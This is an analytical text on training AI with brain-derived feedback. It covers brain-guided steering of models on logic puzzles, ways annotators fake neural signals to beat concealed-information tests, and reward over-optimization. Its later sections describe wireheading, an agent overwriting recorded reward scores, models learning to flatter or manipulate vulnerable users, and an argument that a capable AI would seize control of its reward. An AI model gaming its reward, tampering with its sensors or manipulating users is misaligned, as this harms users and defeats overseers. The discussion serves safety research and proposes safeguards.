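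Logic puzzles have provably right answers, so researchers don't have to decide what counts as a good judgment. Xiao, Du and Lin (2026), in *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, used existing fMRI recordings of ten people solving 70 deduction problems. Some problems were about categories (if all blons are pink and Ken is a blon, then Ken is pink), and others were about order, such as who is slower than whom. Each had three premises and a conclusion to mark as true or false. The participants were right 86.4% of the time on average, and the ten language models scored between 71.4% and 97.1%. About two thirds of the conclusions were true, so always answering "true" would have scored only a few points below the weakest model.

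The team first measured how well the models predicted brain activity in regions associated with deduction. They report that the models explained about 76% of the explainable variance. This percentage is easy to misread because it is the models' correlation with the recordings divided by a noise ceiling of 0.257. The team estimated that ceiling from how well other participants' scans predicted a person's own. The correlation itself was therefore about 0.2, which means the models explained about 4% of the variation in the recordings.

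Most of that score came from telling the two types of problem apart. They use different wording and evoke different brain activity, so a model can do fairly well by predicting the average response to each type. Within a single type, the score fell to about 27% of the ceiling, a correlation of roughly 0.08.

Xiao and colleagues then used the scans to change the models' answers. For each participant and each layer of a model, they fitted a linear map $W$ that predicts the brain response $y$ to a problem from the model's internal activity $x$. They kept $W$ fixed and adjusted $x$ to bring the prediction closer to the recording. In its simplest form, which reduces the squared error, each step is

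$$x \leftarrow x + \eta\, W^\top (y - Wx)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. The term $y - Wx$ is the part of the brain response that the prediction missed, and $W^\top$ converts it into a change in the model's activity. Suppose $x$ is $(1, 1)$ and $W$ is $(0.5, -0.2)$, so the predicted response of a single voxel is 0.3. If the recorded response is 0.8, the gap is 0.5, and the step changes $x$ in the direction $(0.25, -0.1)$. The team usually increased cosine similarity instead, which compares the shape of two patterns and ignores their overall strength.

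### Why every wrong answer could be corrected

In six models, this steering corrected 100% of the wrong answers. The team applied it only where the model had been wrong and the scanned person right. It ran for up to 200 steps, with the model's answer checked every five steps, and stopped as soon as the answer was right. A problem counted as corrected if this worked with any participant's scan, which allowed up to 400 checks per problem. Each problem had only two possible answers, so any change to a wrong answer corrected it. Deciding when to stop also requires the right answer, so the method can't be used on problems that haven't already been solved.

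The comparison with random data is more informative than the 100% figure. The search succeeded less often when the team replaced the scans with random numbers, especially when they allowed only small changes to the model's activity. Scans of the deduction regions also worked better than scans of language regions. This suggests that the scans contributed something, although success rates for individual participants' scans varied from 52% to 86%.

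In a separate check with up to 50 steps, steering also turned right answers into wrong ones, 1.6% of the time with the smallest limit on the change and 37.6% with the largest. Xiao and colleagues expected some of this, since greater similarity to a person's brain activity needn't strengthen an answer that is already right. But it matters to users who don't know which answers are wrong, because they can't steer only those. If a model got 90 of 100 problems right, and steering fixed 70% of its errors and spoiled 37.6% of its right answers, it would fix seven answers and spoil about 34.

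The team averaged the changes that had worked and applied the average to new problems without further search. This improved four of the six models, while changes in random directions didn't help. However, the averaged changes came from searches that had used the answer key, unlike the random directions. Averaging the successful changes from the random-data searches would have been a fairer control.

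### Adding scans to ordinary fine-tuning

The most useful test compared fine-tuning on the right answers alone with fine-tuning on the right answers and brain scans. The second method added a term that rewarded the model for matching the brain activity of people who had solved a problem the model had got wrong. On new problems, with the premises in every possible order, adding scans raised accuracy by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the ten models, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4 points.

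The abstract instead reports a gain of up to 13%. This comes from Mistral 7B on a different type of problem, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The best of five runs with scans scored 83.7%, compared with 70.5% for the best of five without them. The best of five runs is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from a single run.

Some of the 2.2 points didn't depend on brain data. Replacing the scans with random numbers also improved on ordinary fine-tuning, though significantly less than real scans did. A simple code for the right answer did no better than random numbers. These controls are useful, but swapping one person's scans between problems of the same type would be stricter, because it would test whether the improvement depends on the person's brain response to each particular problem.

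The team also adjusted the method for individual models. For three models, the team left out three participants whose scans had steered models poorly. For two others, it used a different similarity measure because the results were slightly better, and it started one of those two from a version already trained on the scans. Ordinary fine-tuning has fewer settings to adjust, so some of a two-point advantage could come from this extra tuning.

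Fine-tuning on the scans didn't consistently improve how well the models predicted brain activity by the usual measure. The team doesn't see this as a failure, because they were trying to correct specific errors, and people make errors too. But it means the gain in accuracy isn't evidence that models reason better when they become more brain-like overall.

A second dataset makes the result more credible. The team used scans of 20 people from the Human Connectome Project who had compared pairs of pictures by shape and texture. They gave five language models written descriptions of the same pictures. Steering corrected about 80% of wrong answers, again more than with random data, and adding scans to fine-tuning again helped. However, for the fine-tuning, the team chose the ten participants whose scans had steered the models best. No independent group has repeated either experiment yet.

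### What brain signals could teach a capable model

Deduction puzzles are useful for testing whether training on brain scans works, but they give developers little reason to adopt it, because a program can generate any number of puzzles with correct answers. Scans still helped Mistral 7B after the team added up to 192 program-generated problems to its training, but a developer could generate thousands for less than the cost of a scanning session. The largest Llama model solved 97.1% of the original problems without any brain data, and the strongest current models can solve much harder problems than three-premise puzzles.

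Xiao and colleagues reply that their method also improved models that were already more accurate than the participants. Like Mineault and colleagues, they see brain data as a form of process supervision. But so far they have only one averaged brain pattern per problem, because most answers took one to three seconds and fMRI is too slow to separate the reasoning steps. They suggest using EEG or MEG to follow longer reasoning.

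*Toward a Reasoning Curriculum for Brain-Trained Foundation Models* proposes a series of experiments that starts with simple, narrow problems and moves to open-ended ones. The open-ended problems would bring the recordings closer to the reasoning that developers want to improve. But harder problems take longer, so each hour of scanning would cover fewer of them, and people would solve them in more varied ways. If two people reached the same conclusion by different routes, averaging their scans might produce a pattern that matches neither route.

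Xiao's method uses an answer key to decide which of the model's answers to correct and which participants to learn from. Brain data might be more useful for questions without an answer key, including moral ones, but developers would need a substitute for the key, such as the majority's verdict. If they used the majority's verdict, they would train the model on the brain activity of people who agreed with it and leave out the dissenters, who might be right.

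Developers could instead use the scans to estimate how settled each person's judgment is, and give less weight to judgments that seem likely to change. To test this, researchers could scan people as they judge a difficult case, then have them read the best arguments on each side. They could then check whether the scans help predict who changes their mind, beyond what people's stated confidence already predicts.

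## When people control or fake their signals

An annotator might fake a reaction, or learn to control the brain region that the decoder relies on. A price or a brand name might also change her reaction, even if she isn't trying to deceive anyone. Brain and body signals can seem more trustworthy than words because people choose what they say or click but supposedly can't choose how their brains respond. The possibility of faked or altered signals therefore matters for one of the uses Mineault and colleagues have in mind, in which a recording could reveal motives that a person's behavior hides.

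### Faking recognition

Psychologists have studied faking mostly in tests for concealed memories, which detect whether a person recognizes something, not whether she is lying. In a typical test, a person suspected of stealing a ring sees words such as "ring", "watch" and "necklace" many times each while electrodes record her brain activity. If she took the ring, the word "ring" should evoke a larger P300 than the others, because it is rare and means something to her.

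In *Simple, effective countermeasures to P300-based tests of detection of concealed information*, Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues (2004) had students commit a mock theft to find out whether people could beat this test. Half learned to respond secretly to the irrelevant items, mostly with tiny movements. Those items then mattered to them too, so the stolen item no longer stood out. In *Lying in the scanner* (2011), Ganis and colleagues had people use covert responses against an fMRI test. The table shows how often each test detected people who had something to hide.

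| Test | Without covert responses | With covert responses |
|---|---|---|
| P300, six crime details at once | 82% | 18% |
| P300, one detail at a time | 92% | 50% |
| fMRI | 100% | 33% |

The P300 experiments were small. The first row compares 9 of 11 people with 2 of 11. The paper gives a p-value of 0.08 for that drop, but the counts give about 0.009, so the evidence is stronger than reported.

Reaction times revealed some of the cheating. In the six-detail test, people who used covert responses pressed the buttons more slowly on average, but at least five of the 11 were as fast as people who didn't, and all five beat the test. In the one-detail test, covert responses slowed everyone enough to reveal the cheating. When the same people retook that test a week later without covert responses, their reaction times returned to normal, but the test still detected only 58% of them. If preference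 signals behaved the same way, an annotator who cheated one week might produce misleading recordings the next, with nothing in her behavior to show it.

People may not need a covert response to hide what they know. In *Intentional retrieval suppression can conceal guilty knowledge in ERP memory detection tests*, Bergström, Anderson and colleagues (2013) ran two experiments with 24 people each. Participants imagined burgling houses, then tried to keep all memory of the burglary out of mind when they read the names of the objects they had found. When reminders of the burglary were as common as other words, suppression made the P300 indistinguishable from an innocent person's. When reminders were rare, as they usually are in these tests, suppression only made it smaller. Averaged over both experiments and all scoring methods, the test caught an extra 22% of participants when they cooperated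 than when they suppressed the memory. Responses to the other words didn't change, so participants weren't just paying less attention.

Rosenfeld's laboratory has disputed this result, arguing that the groups of words also differed in how much people had rehearsed them. *Suppressing Unwanted Memories Reduces Their Unintended Influences*, a 2017 review, describes an experiment in which suppression weakened the P300 but strengthened a negative wave that followed. Measuring from the peak of the P300 to the bottom of the negative wave still identified the people who were suppressing.

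Evidence on whether people can beat tests that use body signals is mixed. Studies summarized in *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (2019) found that deliberate tricks sometimes reduced detection of concealed information from skin conductance, sometimes had no effect, and in one case increased it. For a test based on eye movements, *Resistance of a short-term memory concealed information test with famous faces* (2023) found that individual feedback effectively trained people to thwart the test, but a trained classifier could still identify which faces they knew.

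### Tests designed to resist faking

Rosenfeld's group responded to its own findings by designing a test that is harder to beat, the Complex Trial Protocol. In the older test, a person must decide whether each item requires a special button press, which takes attention away from the item. In the newer test, she presses a button meaning "I saw it" for every item, and a separate task follows about a second later. With more attention free for the item, recognition should produce a larger P300 that is harder to hide among faked ones.

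By 2016 more than a dozen studies had used this test, mostly with good results, but no independent team had checked it. *The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol* (Lukács, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) tested 60 people, most of whom saw their own surname mixed in with six others. Comparing the response to a person's own name with the average response to all the other names gave an AUC of 0.98 for people who used no tricks. The AUC was 0.93 to 0.94 for those who covertly responded to two of the other names, so the tricks made little difference.

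Covert responses made a large difference when the team looked only for the name with the strongest response, which would have been the wrong name for 13 of the 31 people who used them and one of the 15 who didn't. Reaction times didn't help separate real recognition from fake. People took an average of 525 milliseconds to respond to their own names and 532 to the names they had secretly targeted, compared with 488 for the other names.

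Preference labeling has the same weakness, because developers don't know in advance which answer the annotator prefers and have to pick the one that gets the more favorable response. They also can't switch to the comparison that held up, because when there are only two answers, "the average of all the others" is just the other answer. Faking might even be easier here, since few people react as strongly to a slightly better chatbot answer as they do to their own name. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (2020), a legal and scientific review, also says that a weakness of these tests is their need to compare responses to different kinds of items.

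The other independent check, *An independent validation of the EEG based complex trial protocol* (2021), reports that the test detected 15 of 16 people who used no tricks and 14 of 15 who tried to beat it by counting backwards throughout, with no false alarms among 14 innocent people. These results are less informative than they look, because Rosenfeld and colleagues had already noted in 2004 that counting backwards did little against the older test. People who counted also made more mistakes in the task, which would help to expose them.

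Another approach is to measure a reaction that the person hasn't prepared for. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *The effect of mental countermeasures*, told participants after each item whether the machine thought they were lying. The verdicts were random, except on an item that all participants had seen. Covert responses reduced the AUC for recognition from 0.82 to 0.69. The AUC for the P300 to the verdict was 0.80 without covert responses and 0.86 with them. Presumably, people who had stolen the ring cared more about the verdict on it, whether or not they made covert responses. A labeling team could similarly show an annotator the label it had decoded and record her reaction. But a strong reaction would show only that the label mattered to her, and an annoying mistake by the decoder would matter to her too.

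Showing items very quickly gives people less opportunity to cheat. *Breakthrough percepts of familiar faces* (2026) cites earlier work in which people couldn't beat a test that flashed names in a rapid stream, though the researchers have yet to confirm this with faces. A developer could perhaps use this method for logos or pictures, but not for comparing two explanations of a tax rule, because people can't read them that fast.

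### Learning to control a reward signal

In neurofeedback, people watch a live display of their own brain activity, such as a bar that rises with activity in one region, and try different thoughts until they find some that change the display. Researchers have used neurofeedback on the midbrain regions that send dopamine to the ventral striatum, which is relevant because Donoso would derive a reward from the striatum.

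In 2013, Sulzer and colleagues had 32 people imagine rewarding scenes while a scanner tracked activity in a part of the midbrain involved in reward. Participants could raise the activity somewhat before receiving any feedback. Accurate feedback improved their control, but feedback that moved in the wrong direction didn't. So people can increase activity in the brain's reward system just by imagining something pleasant.

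MacInnes and colleagues (2016) tested whether people could still do this without the display. Before training, participants who tried to motivate themselves didn't reliably activate the ventral tegmental area, part of the same midbrain system. After training with feedback, they could activate it without the display, while people who had received false feedback or none could not. The test came straight after training, so it doesn't show whether the skill would last for weeks. Another group trained on the nucleus accumbens, the region used in neuroforecasting, and failed to sustain activity there. That is mildly reassuring for using the accumbens as a signal, though longer or better training might succeed.

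People also differ in how well they keep control of their signals. *Analysis of individual differences in neurofeedback training illuminates successful self-regulation* (2022) examined 59 people, 43 of whom had received standard feedback on their midbrain activity. Those who could regulate this activity without feedback showed more activity in regions involved in cognitive control. Looking for cognitive control activity may not reliably detect faking, because an honest annotator working through a difficult answer could show it too.

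If a developer uses activity in the striatum to measure an annotator's opinion of an answer, the annotator might also raise that signal by enjoying control of the display. *Success and failure of controlling the real‐time functional magnetic resonance imaging neurofeedback* (2019) found that activity in the front part of the striatum rose while people regulated their brain activity with feedback, and rose more in those who did it well.

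Most annotators would have no scanner at home and no display to practice with. But a company could accidentally give them a crude form of neurofeedback if its app showed an "engagement" score after each answer or if it paid a bonus for clear signals. Annotators would then have a reason to experiment with their signals and a way to see what worked. The safest policy is to show annotators nothing derived from the decoder and to pay them the same whatever it outputs.

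### Changing a response with a price

In 2008 Plassmann and colleagues gave 20 people sips of wine in a scanner and told them a price for each. Two of the three wines were served twice at different prices, one of them at $5 and $45, and participants thought they were tasting five different wines. They said they liked the same wine more at the higher price, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region linked to experienced pleasure, was also higher. In a later tasting without prices, the difference in ratings disappeared.

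Schmidt and colleagues reported a similar effect in 2017. They served 30 people the same wine at stated prices of 3, 6 and 18 euros, and found that higher prices increased both people's ratings of the wine and activity in the brain's valuation regions. Plassmann was also on this team, so the study isn't an independent replication.

The participants in these experiments weren't faking, and they may really have enjoyed the wine more when they thought it was expensive. But the developers of a wine-recommending AI would want to know which wine was better, and the brain scans would have misled them in the same way as the ratings, because beliefs about the price influenced both.

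Annotators may respond more warmly to an answer if they know it comes from a famous company's newest model, much as a price can affect how people respond to a product. Developers can hide the models' names, and they can measure the effect by showing different people the same answer under different names. A confident tone or a list of references may also make an answer feel more valuable, but these influences are harder to deal with because developers can't remove them without changing the answer. Real references may also be a good reason to prefer an answer.

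### What an annotator could gain

Paid annotators have less reason to fake than suspects do, and many of those who cheat probably want to finish sooner. Someone who stares at the screen without reading produces noise, which a developer could mistake for the signal of a person who is hard to decode. Lukács and colleagues dealt with this by stopping participants at nine random moments and asking them to repeat the last name they had seen. A labeling team could ask a short question about the answer the annotator just read.

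An offer of money doesn't seem to change the P300 by itself. Rosenfeld, Davydova and colleagues (2019), in *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol*, asked 64 students to pretend that a head injury had damaged their memory. The researchers encouraged two of the three groups to beat the test and paid one of those two for succeeding, but told nobody how to do it. The P300 effect was about the same in all three groups. Skin conductance responses, by contrast, are usually stronger in people who are motivated to beat a test. These students were only acting as patients, though, and an annotator with a real stake in the result would have time to look up a way to beat the test.

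Some annotators might have a stake in the result. One could own shares in a company whose chatbot is in the comparison, and another could want the AI to share her politics. For them, clicking a false answer is easier and more effective than faking a reaction. Suppose the decoder correctly identifies a reaction 67% of the time, whether the reaction is real or a perfect imitation. Faking then raises an annotator's chance of getting the label she wants from 33% to 67%, so she gains about one label for every three fakes, while every false click gains one.

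However, the decoder's errors also make the faking harder to detect. Suppose the annotator honestly prefers the favored company's answer in half of all pairs. The table shows what happens if she fakes that preference in some of the other pairs, and how many pairs developers would need for an 80% chance of noticing.

| Method | Share of pairs she cheats on | Labels favoring the company | Pairs needed |
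|---|---|---|---|
| Faked brain response | 50% | 67% | about 65 |
| False click | 5% | 55% | about 780 |
| Faked brain response | 5% | 51.7% | about 6,800 |

These figures assume that developers know her honest preference rate is 50%. In practice they would have to estimate it from other people, whose tastes may differ from hers.

A participant might be able to mislead a decoder without controlling her brain activity. If she clicked the opposite of what she thought throughout a calibration session, the decoder would learn to treat her dislike as approval. Her honest reactions would then produce false labels until the decoder was recalibrated. Developers could look for this by comparing her decoder with one trained on other people, but only if the general decoder worked on her.

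The simplest cross-check is to ask annotators to click their choice on a random sample of pairs and see whether the clicks match the decoded labels. A match doesn't prove honesty, since an annotator can fake a reaction and then click the matching choice. Comparing an annotator's labels with other people's makes faking harder to hide, but it also makes honest people with unusual opinions look suspicious.

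A better check would leave the annotator worse off if she lied. A developer could let her use one of the two chatbots for her own work for a month and see whether she picks the one her recordings favored. If she chooses the other chatbot, or switches to it after a week, the developer has good reason to examine her labels. This would test only her overall preference, so it would probably miss someone who faked her reactions to a few political questions but was honest about everything else.

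## When an AI optimizes a reward read from people's brains

Even if every annotator is honest, the AI can learn to exploit the decoder's mistakes, because training reinforces whatever behavior raises the score. If flattering a reader raises the score more easily than giving her good advice, the AI will learn to flatter.

This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimize it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original observation about monetary policy in 1975. Here the measure is the decoder's score, which is meant to track what the person would want after thinking about it.

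### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four forms of the law, which often occur together. Regressional Goodhart happens whenever the score equals the goal plus noise. The highest-scoring answer is probably better than average, but noise probably also raised its score, so it is worse than its score suggests.

In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches cases where the usual relationship between score and goal no longer holds. A decoder might work well on answers like those annotators read during the recordings, but give a very high score to strange text unlike any of them.

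Causal Goodhart happens when someone acts on the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal. Suppose readers' heart rates fall when an answer solves their problem. A developer who trains a chatbot to lower heart rates may get soothing answers that don't solve the problem.

Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the developer's, such as an annotator who fakes her reactions to favor a company. An AI with different goals could also be an adversary if it knew how the decoder worked.

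### Choosing the highest score

Suppose a chatbot writes several answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest decoded score. Each score is

$$S = V + \varepsilon$$

where $V$ is the answer's true value and $\varepsilon$ is the decoder's error. Let both follow bell curves, with a variance of 1 for the true value and 3 for the error. This decoder picks the better of two answers two thirds of the time, about as often as the 67% decoder in earlier examples. On average, only a quarter of the winning score is true value. The last column of the table changes one assumption, explained below.

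| Answers to choose from | Winning score | True value | Error | True value if 1% of answers flatter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 | −0.72 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 | −1.25 |

With ordinary errors, choosing from more answers still helps, but the real improvement is much smaller than the rise in score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes regressional Goodhart as seemingly the easiest form to deal with, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here the developer could divide every score by four, which would make her expectations realistic but leave the same answer with the highest score.

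In the last column, one answer in 100 flatters the reader. These answers are worth two points less than average, but the flattery adds 20 points to their scores. A set of ten answers usually contains no flattering one, but a set of 100 contains at least one 63% of the time, and a flattering answer then almost always gets the highest score. Yet the decoder's accuracy on random pairs falls only from 66.7% to 65.5%, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely detect the problem.

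El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the effect of further optimization depends on how often very large errors occur. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless and strong when it is harmful. Long-tailed errors, in which extreme values are fairly common, make the strong version more likely.

### Over-optimization in reward models

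Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect using a large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model's output against the smaller ones. The true score, given by the large model, rose at first and then fell. When they chose the best of many answers, the gain followed

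$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the drift from the original model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance it has disappeared. Gao and colleagues also warned that their language models weren't capable enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that the pattern might break down for models that were.

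How much optimization is safe also depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model the gain in true value is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the drift, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in true value, and $p$ is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further drift doesn't raise this limit, and the language model may just be exploiting the reward model's errors. Ten times as many comparisons justify adding only about 2.3 to $K$.

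The team tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons ($M$), choosing the best of up to 8,192 answers. The highest true score grew roughly as the square root of $\log M$, as predicted, although $\log M$ fit almost as well for the smallest reward model. If the gain were exactly proportional to that square root, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

In some runs, Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to change 33.6% of the labels, close to the error rate of the decoder in the example. The same pattern held, with a slightly looser fit. This is encouraging for brain labels, but the added errors were random and most likely when two answers were about equally good. A decoder that always mistakes amusement for approval would instead make systematic errors.

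Collecting 300,000 brain labels would take over 2,300 hours at 28 seconds each, the time per label in Zhang and colleagues' picture experiment. A developer with only a few hundred brain labels should therefore optimize against them much less than against a large set of clicks.

### From electrodes in rats to AI

In 1954 the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to send an electric current into certain parts of their own brains. In later experiments, some rats chose the current over food until they starved. (The rats may have wanted the current without liking it, in Berridge's sense.)

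AI researchers call it wireheading when an AI gets reward by acting on the reward signal or its source, without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an AI rewrite what it observes. They argued that an AI seeking only reward would use it to show itself whatever earned the most reward.

An AI trained on brain signals could raise its reward in three ways:

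1. It could tamper with the sensor or the computer attached to it. For example, an agent with access to the laboratory's files could overwrite the recorded scores.
2. It could fool the decoder. A picture might make viewers blink in a way that the decoder mistakes for approval.
3. It could change the person so that the signal rises. A chatbot might make a lonely user depend on its praise, so that she responds more and more strongly to it.

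Restricting the AI's access to files and equipment protects against tampering. Comparing decoded labels with people's considered judgments can reveal when the AI has fooled the decoder. Changes the AI makes to the person are harder to detect because the equipment and decoder both work correctly, and she may sincerely say she likes the answers.

In a proposal like Donoso's, a second model predicts the brain's response to answers that no annotator reads. The most immediate risk is that the language model could learn to exploit the second model's errors without affecting anyone's brain. The penalty for drift limits this risk. Donoso discusses noise, cost and differences between people as technical challenges, but doesn't mention that training might exploit the signal.

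### Treating the signal as evidence

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that developers should separate the reward signal from the reward itself. The reward is how well the AI serves people's preferences. The AI can't observe these directly, so a smile, a click or a brain response is only evidence about them. An AI designed this way would gain nothing by tampering with a headset, because it couldn't learn what the person wanted from a signal it had faked.

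Suppose such an AI puts a joke in an answer about taxes and the reader's ventral striatum responds. The joke could explain the response, so the AI shouldn't conclude that the tax advice was good. An AI trained to maximize striatal activity would instead add more jokes.

Under Russell's approach, the AI still needs an accurate idea of how brain responses relate to preferences. If it wrongly assumes that pleasure always means approval, it will misunderstand people's preferences even when it is trying to satisfy them. The approach also doesn't settle which preferences count if the AI can change them. An AI that serves whatever people want might find it easier to make them want less than to give them what they already want.

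Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable AI would probably tamper with its reward. Their argument can be applied to an AI rewarded through a reader's EEG headset. The AI's experience would fit two explanations equally well, that its reward depends on whether the reader approves or that it depends on the number the computer receives. The AI could test this by changing the number and seeing whether its reward rose. If it did, the AI would have reason to secure control of the number and prevent people from interfering, which they argue could be catastrophic.

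The argument assumes the AI can think of both explanations, plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong built-in bias toward the one we intended, and can test them without giving up much. It also assumes the AI has actions available that would let it take control, and that it could outmaneuver people who tried to stop it.

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) gives reasons to doubt that training would produce an AI with this aim. Reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it, so an AI rewarded for helpful answers may learn to help without pursuing the reward itself. Developers could also discourage experiments, for instance by ending a run whenever the recording equipment behaves oddly. A language model that trains on stored labels and then stops learning has little opportunity to run the experiment.

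The argument applies better to an agent that keeps learning while it controls a computer. But over-optimization can happen without the AI reasoning about its reward, because training can reinforce flattery before the AI can work out why flattery raises the reward.

### Images and sentences that drive the brain

Experiments on monkeys show that an optimized picture can control brain activity. In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) trained a network to predict how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images, then used it to design images that should strongly activate those neurons. These images activated the neurons about 40% more on average than natural images did.

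Ponce and colleagues (2019) used a program that showed a monkey a batch of images, measured how fast a neuron fired in response to each, and bred new images from those that made it fire fastest. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* describes a later version, which showed each image for a tenth of a second and used the firing rate as its score. A developer who rewarded an image generator with live brain responses would create the same loop.

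*Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024) did something similar in people, using text. The researchers scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences and trained a model to predict the response of the brain's language regions. They then searched 1.8 million sentences for those with the highest and lowest predicted responses, and tested them on new people. In a smaller experiment, they had the model rewrite random sentences instead. The table compares responses to these sentences with responses to ordinary ones.

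| Method | New people | Meant to raise activity | Meant to lower activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sentence types mixed | 3 | +85.7% | −97.5% |
| Search, sentence types in blocks | 4 | +12.9% | −56.6% |
| Rewriting | 2 | +57% | No reduction |

The percentages depend heavily on the experimental design and can make the effects look larger than they are. In the first row, the increase was about 0.27 standard deviations. Still, the effect was in the predicted direction when new people read new sentences.

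The sentences that raised activity were odd, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." Those that lowered it included "We were sitting on the couch." Across 2,000 sentences, activity was lower for sentences that people rated as more grammatical (a correlation of −0.35) or more plausible (−0.38), so an AI rewarded for activating these regions would tend to write worse English. The rewriting method often produced something like a list of words, a kind of text absent from the prediction model's training data. This is probably why it failed to lower activity, which would make it an experimental example of extremal Goodhart.

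In *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*, Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) tested pictures on six people. Pictures chosen or generated to activate brain regions that respond to faces, bodies or words activated those regions more than pictures chosen for an average response. The better the model predicted a person's brain activity, the more the pictures affected that person, so improving prediction may also increase control over brain activity.

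The team then generated face pictures tailored to each individual. In the targeted brain region, these had no significant advantage over pictures made for other people. In three other face-processing regions, they had an advantage of 0.11 to 0.18 on a standardized scale. Tailoring therefore adds a little, at least with a small amount of data from each person.

These experiments changed brain activity while people looked at the screen, and none tested whether the effect lasted. They also mostly targeted vision and language, not reward. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* extends the method to a model of the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, but an image that activates the model may not activate the brain. The evidence shows that an AI could learn to raise a brain signal, but it is far from showing that an AI could change what someone wants.

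### Manipulation without a headset

An AI can learn to manipulate people from ordinary feedback, without brain data. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot acting as a therapist learned to encourage harmful behavior in users who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and treat everyone else normally. Extra safety training sometimes made the manipulation subtler. Because the users were simulated, the study doesn't show how often real people would reward such behavior.

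OpenAI had a related problem with ratings from ChatGPT users. On April 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI, the update had, among other changes, added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the main reward that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had given good results, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

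*MindPilot* included an experiment on mood besides its EEG experiments. Ten people rated how happy each picture made them feel, and the program used the ratings to choose or generate the next pictures. Average ratings rose from 0.45 to 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1 over ten rounds. A comparison with randomly chosen pictures would show how much of the rise came from the optimization. This experiment used no brain signals, and the ratings were enough to steer the program.

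### What brain data makes worse

Flattery, padding and tampering are possible with any kind of feedback, but brain data makes some of these problems harder to control. If a user notices that a chatbot is flattering her, she can refuse to click "like", but she may not be able to stop herself from enjoying the compliment. A reward based on her brain's response would then keep encouraging flattery she has decided to reject.

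Errors are also harder to find in a decoded score. A developer who reads the answers that people clicked can often guess why they liked them, but a decoded score comes with no such explanation. *MindPilot* acknowledges that different pictures can produce similar EEG responses, so a system may reach the desired EEG pattern by showing the person something quite different from what its designers intended.

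The risk is greatest if companies record users' brain signals while they talk to a chatbot. Donoso's proposed training uses recordings made in advance, but he also imagines future chatbots that adjust the tone or length of their replies to a user's brain signals. He imagines companies collecting her reactions as new training data, in a "neural feedback loop". Such a chatbot could try different approaches on the same person and learn which ones affect her most.

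Brain data could also expose some manipulation. If a user clicks "like" out of politeness but her recordings repeatedly suggest discomfort, the developer has a reason to ask her about it. Asking her is much safer than training the AI to make the discomfort signal disappear.

### Safeguards

The simplest protection is to collect all the recordings before training and never let the AI being trained interact with the people who supply them. The AI then can't change those people or experiment on their reactions, but it can still exploit a reward model trained on the recordings. Using DPO doesn't avoid this. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier research found the same rise and fall in methods without a separate reward model.

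Limiting optimization helps more directly. In the flattery example, choosing from ten answers gave a true value of 0.51, compared with −0.72 for choosing from 100. Another option is quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. The developer picks at random from, say, the top tenth of answers instead of taking the highest-scoring one. In the example, flattering answers would then be picked only about 10% of the time, however many answers the chatbot wrote, and the average true value would be about 0.61. The drawback is that the developer also gives up some of the best answers.

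Several signals are better than one if they fail in different ways. A developer could train on an answer only when the brain decoder, a click-based reward model and a fact-checker all rate it well. If flattery raises an answer's ratings from the decoder and the click-based model but not from the fact-checker, the disagreement shows that the answer needs a closer look. Combining five EEG decoders trained on the same recordings would help much less, because they would probably make the same mistakes. Research has found that groups of reward models reduce over-optimization but don't eliminate it.

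When the signals disagree, the person's considered judgment should decide. A week later, a developer could tell users how the chatbot tried to influence them, ask whether the advice helped, and give their judgment priority over both the click and the recording. This takes time, so it can cover only a sample of the chatbot's answers, but the sample can show when the faster signals are wrong.

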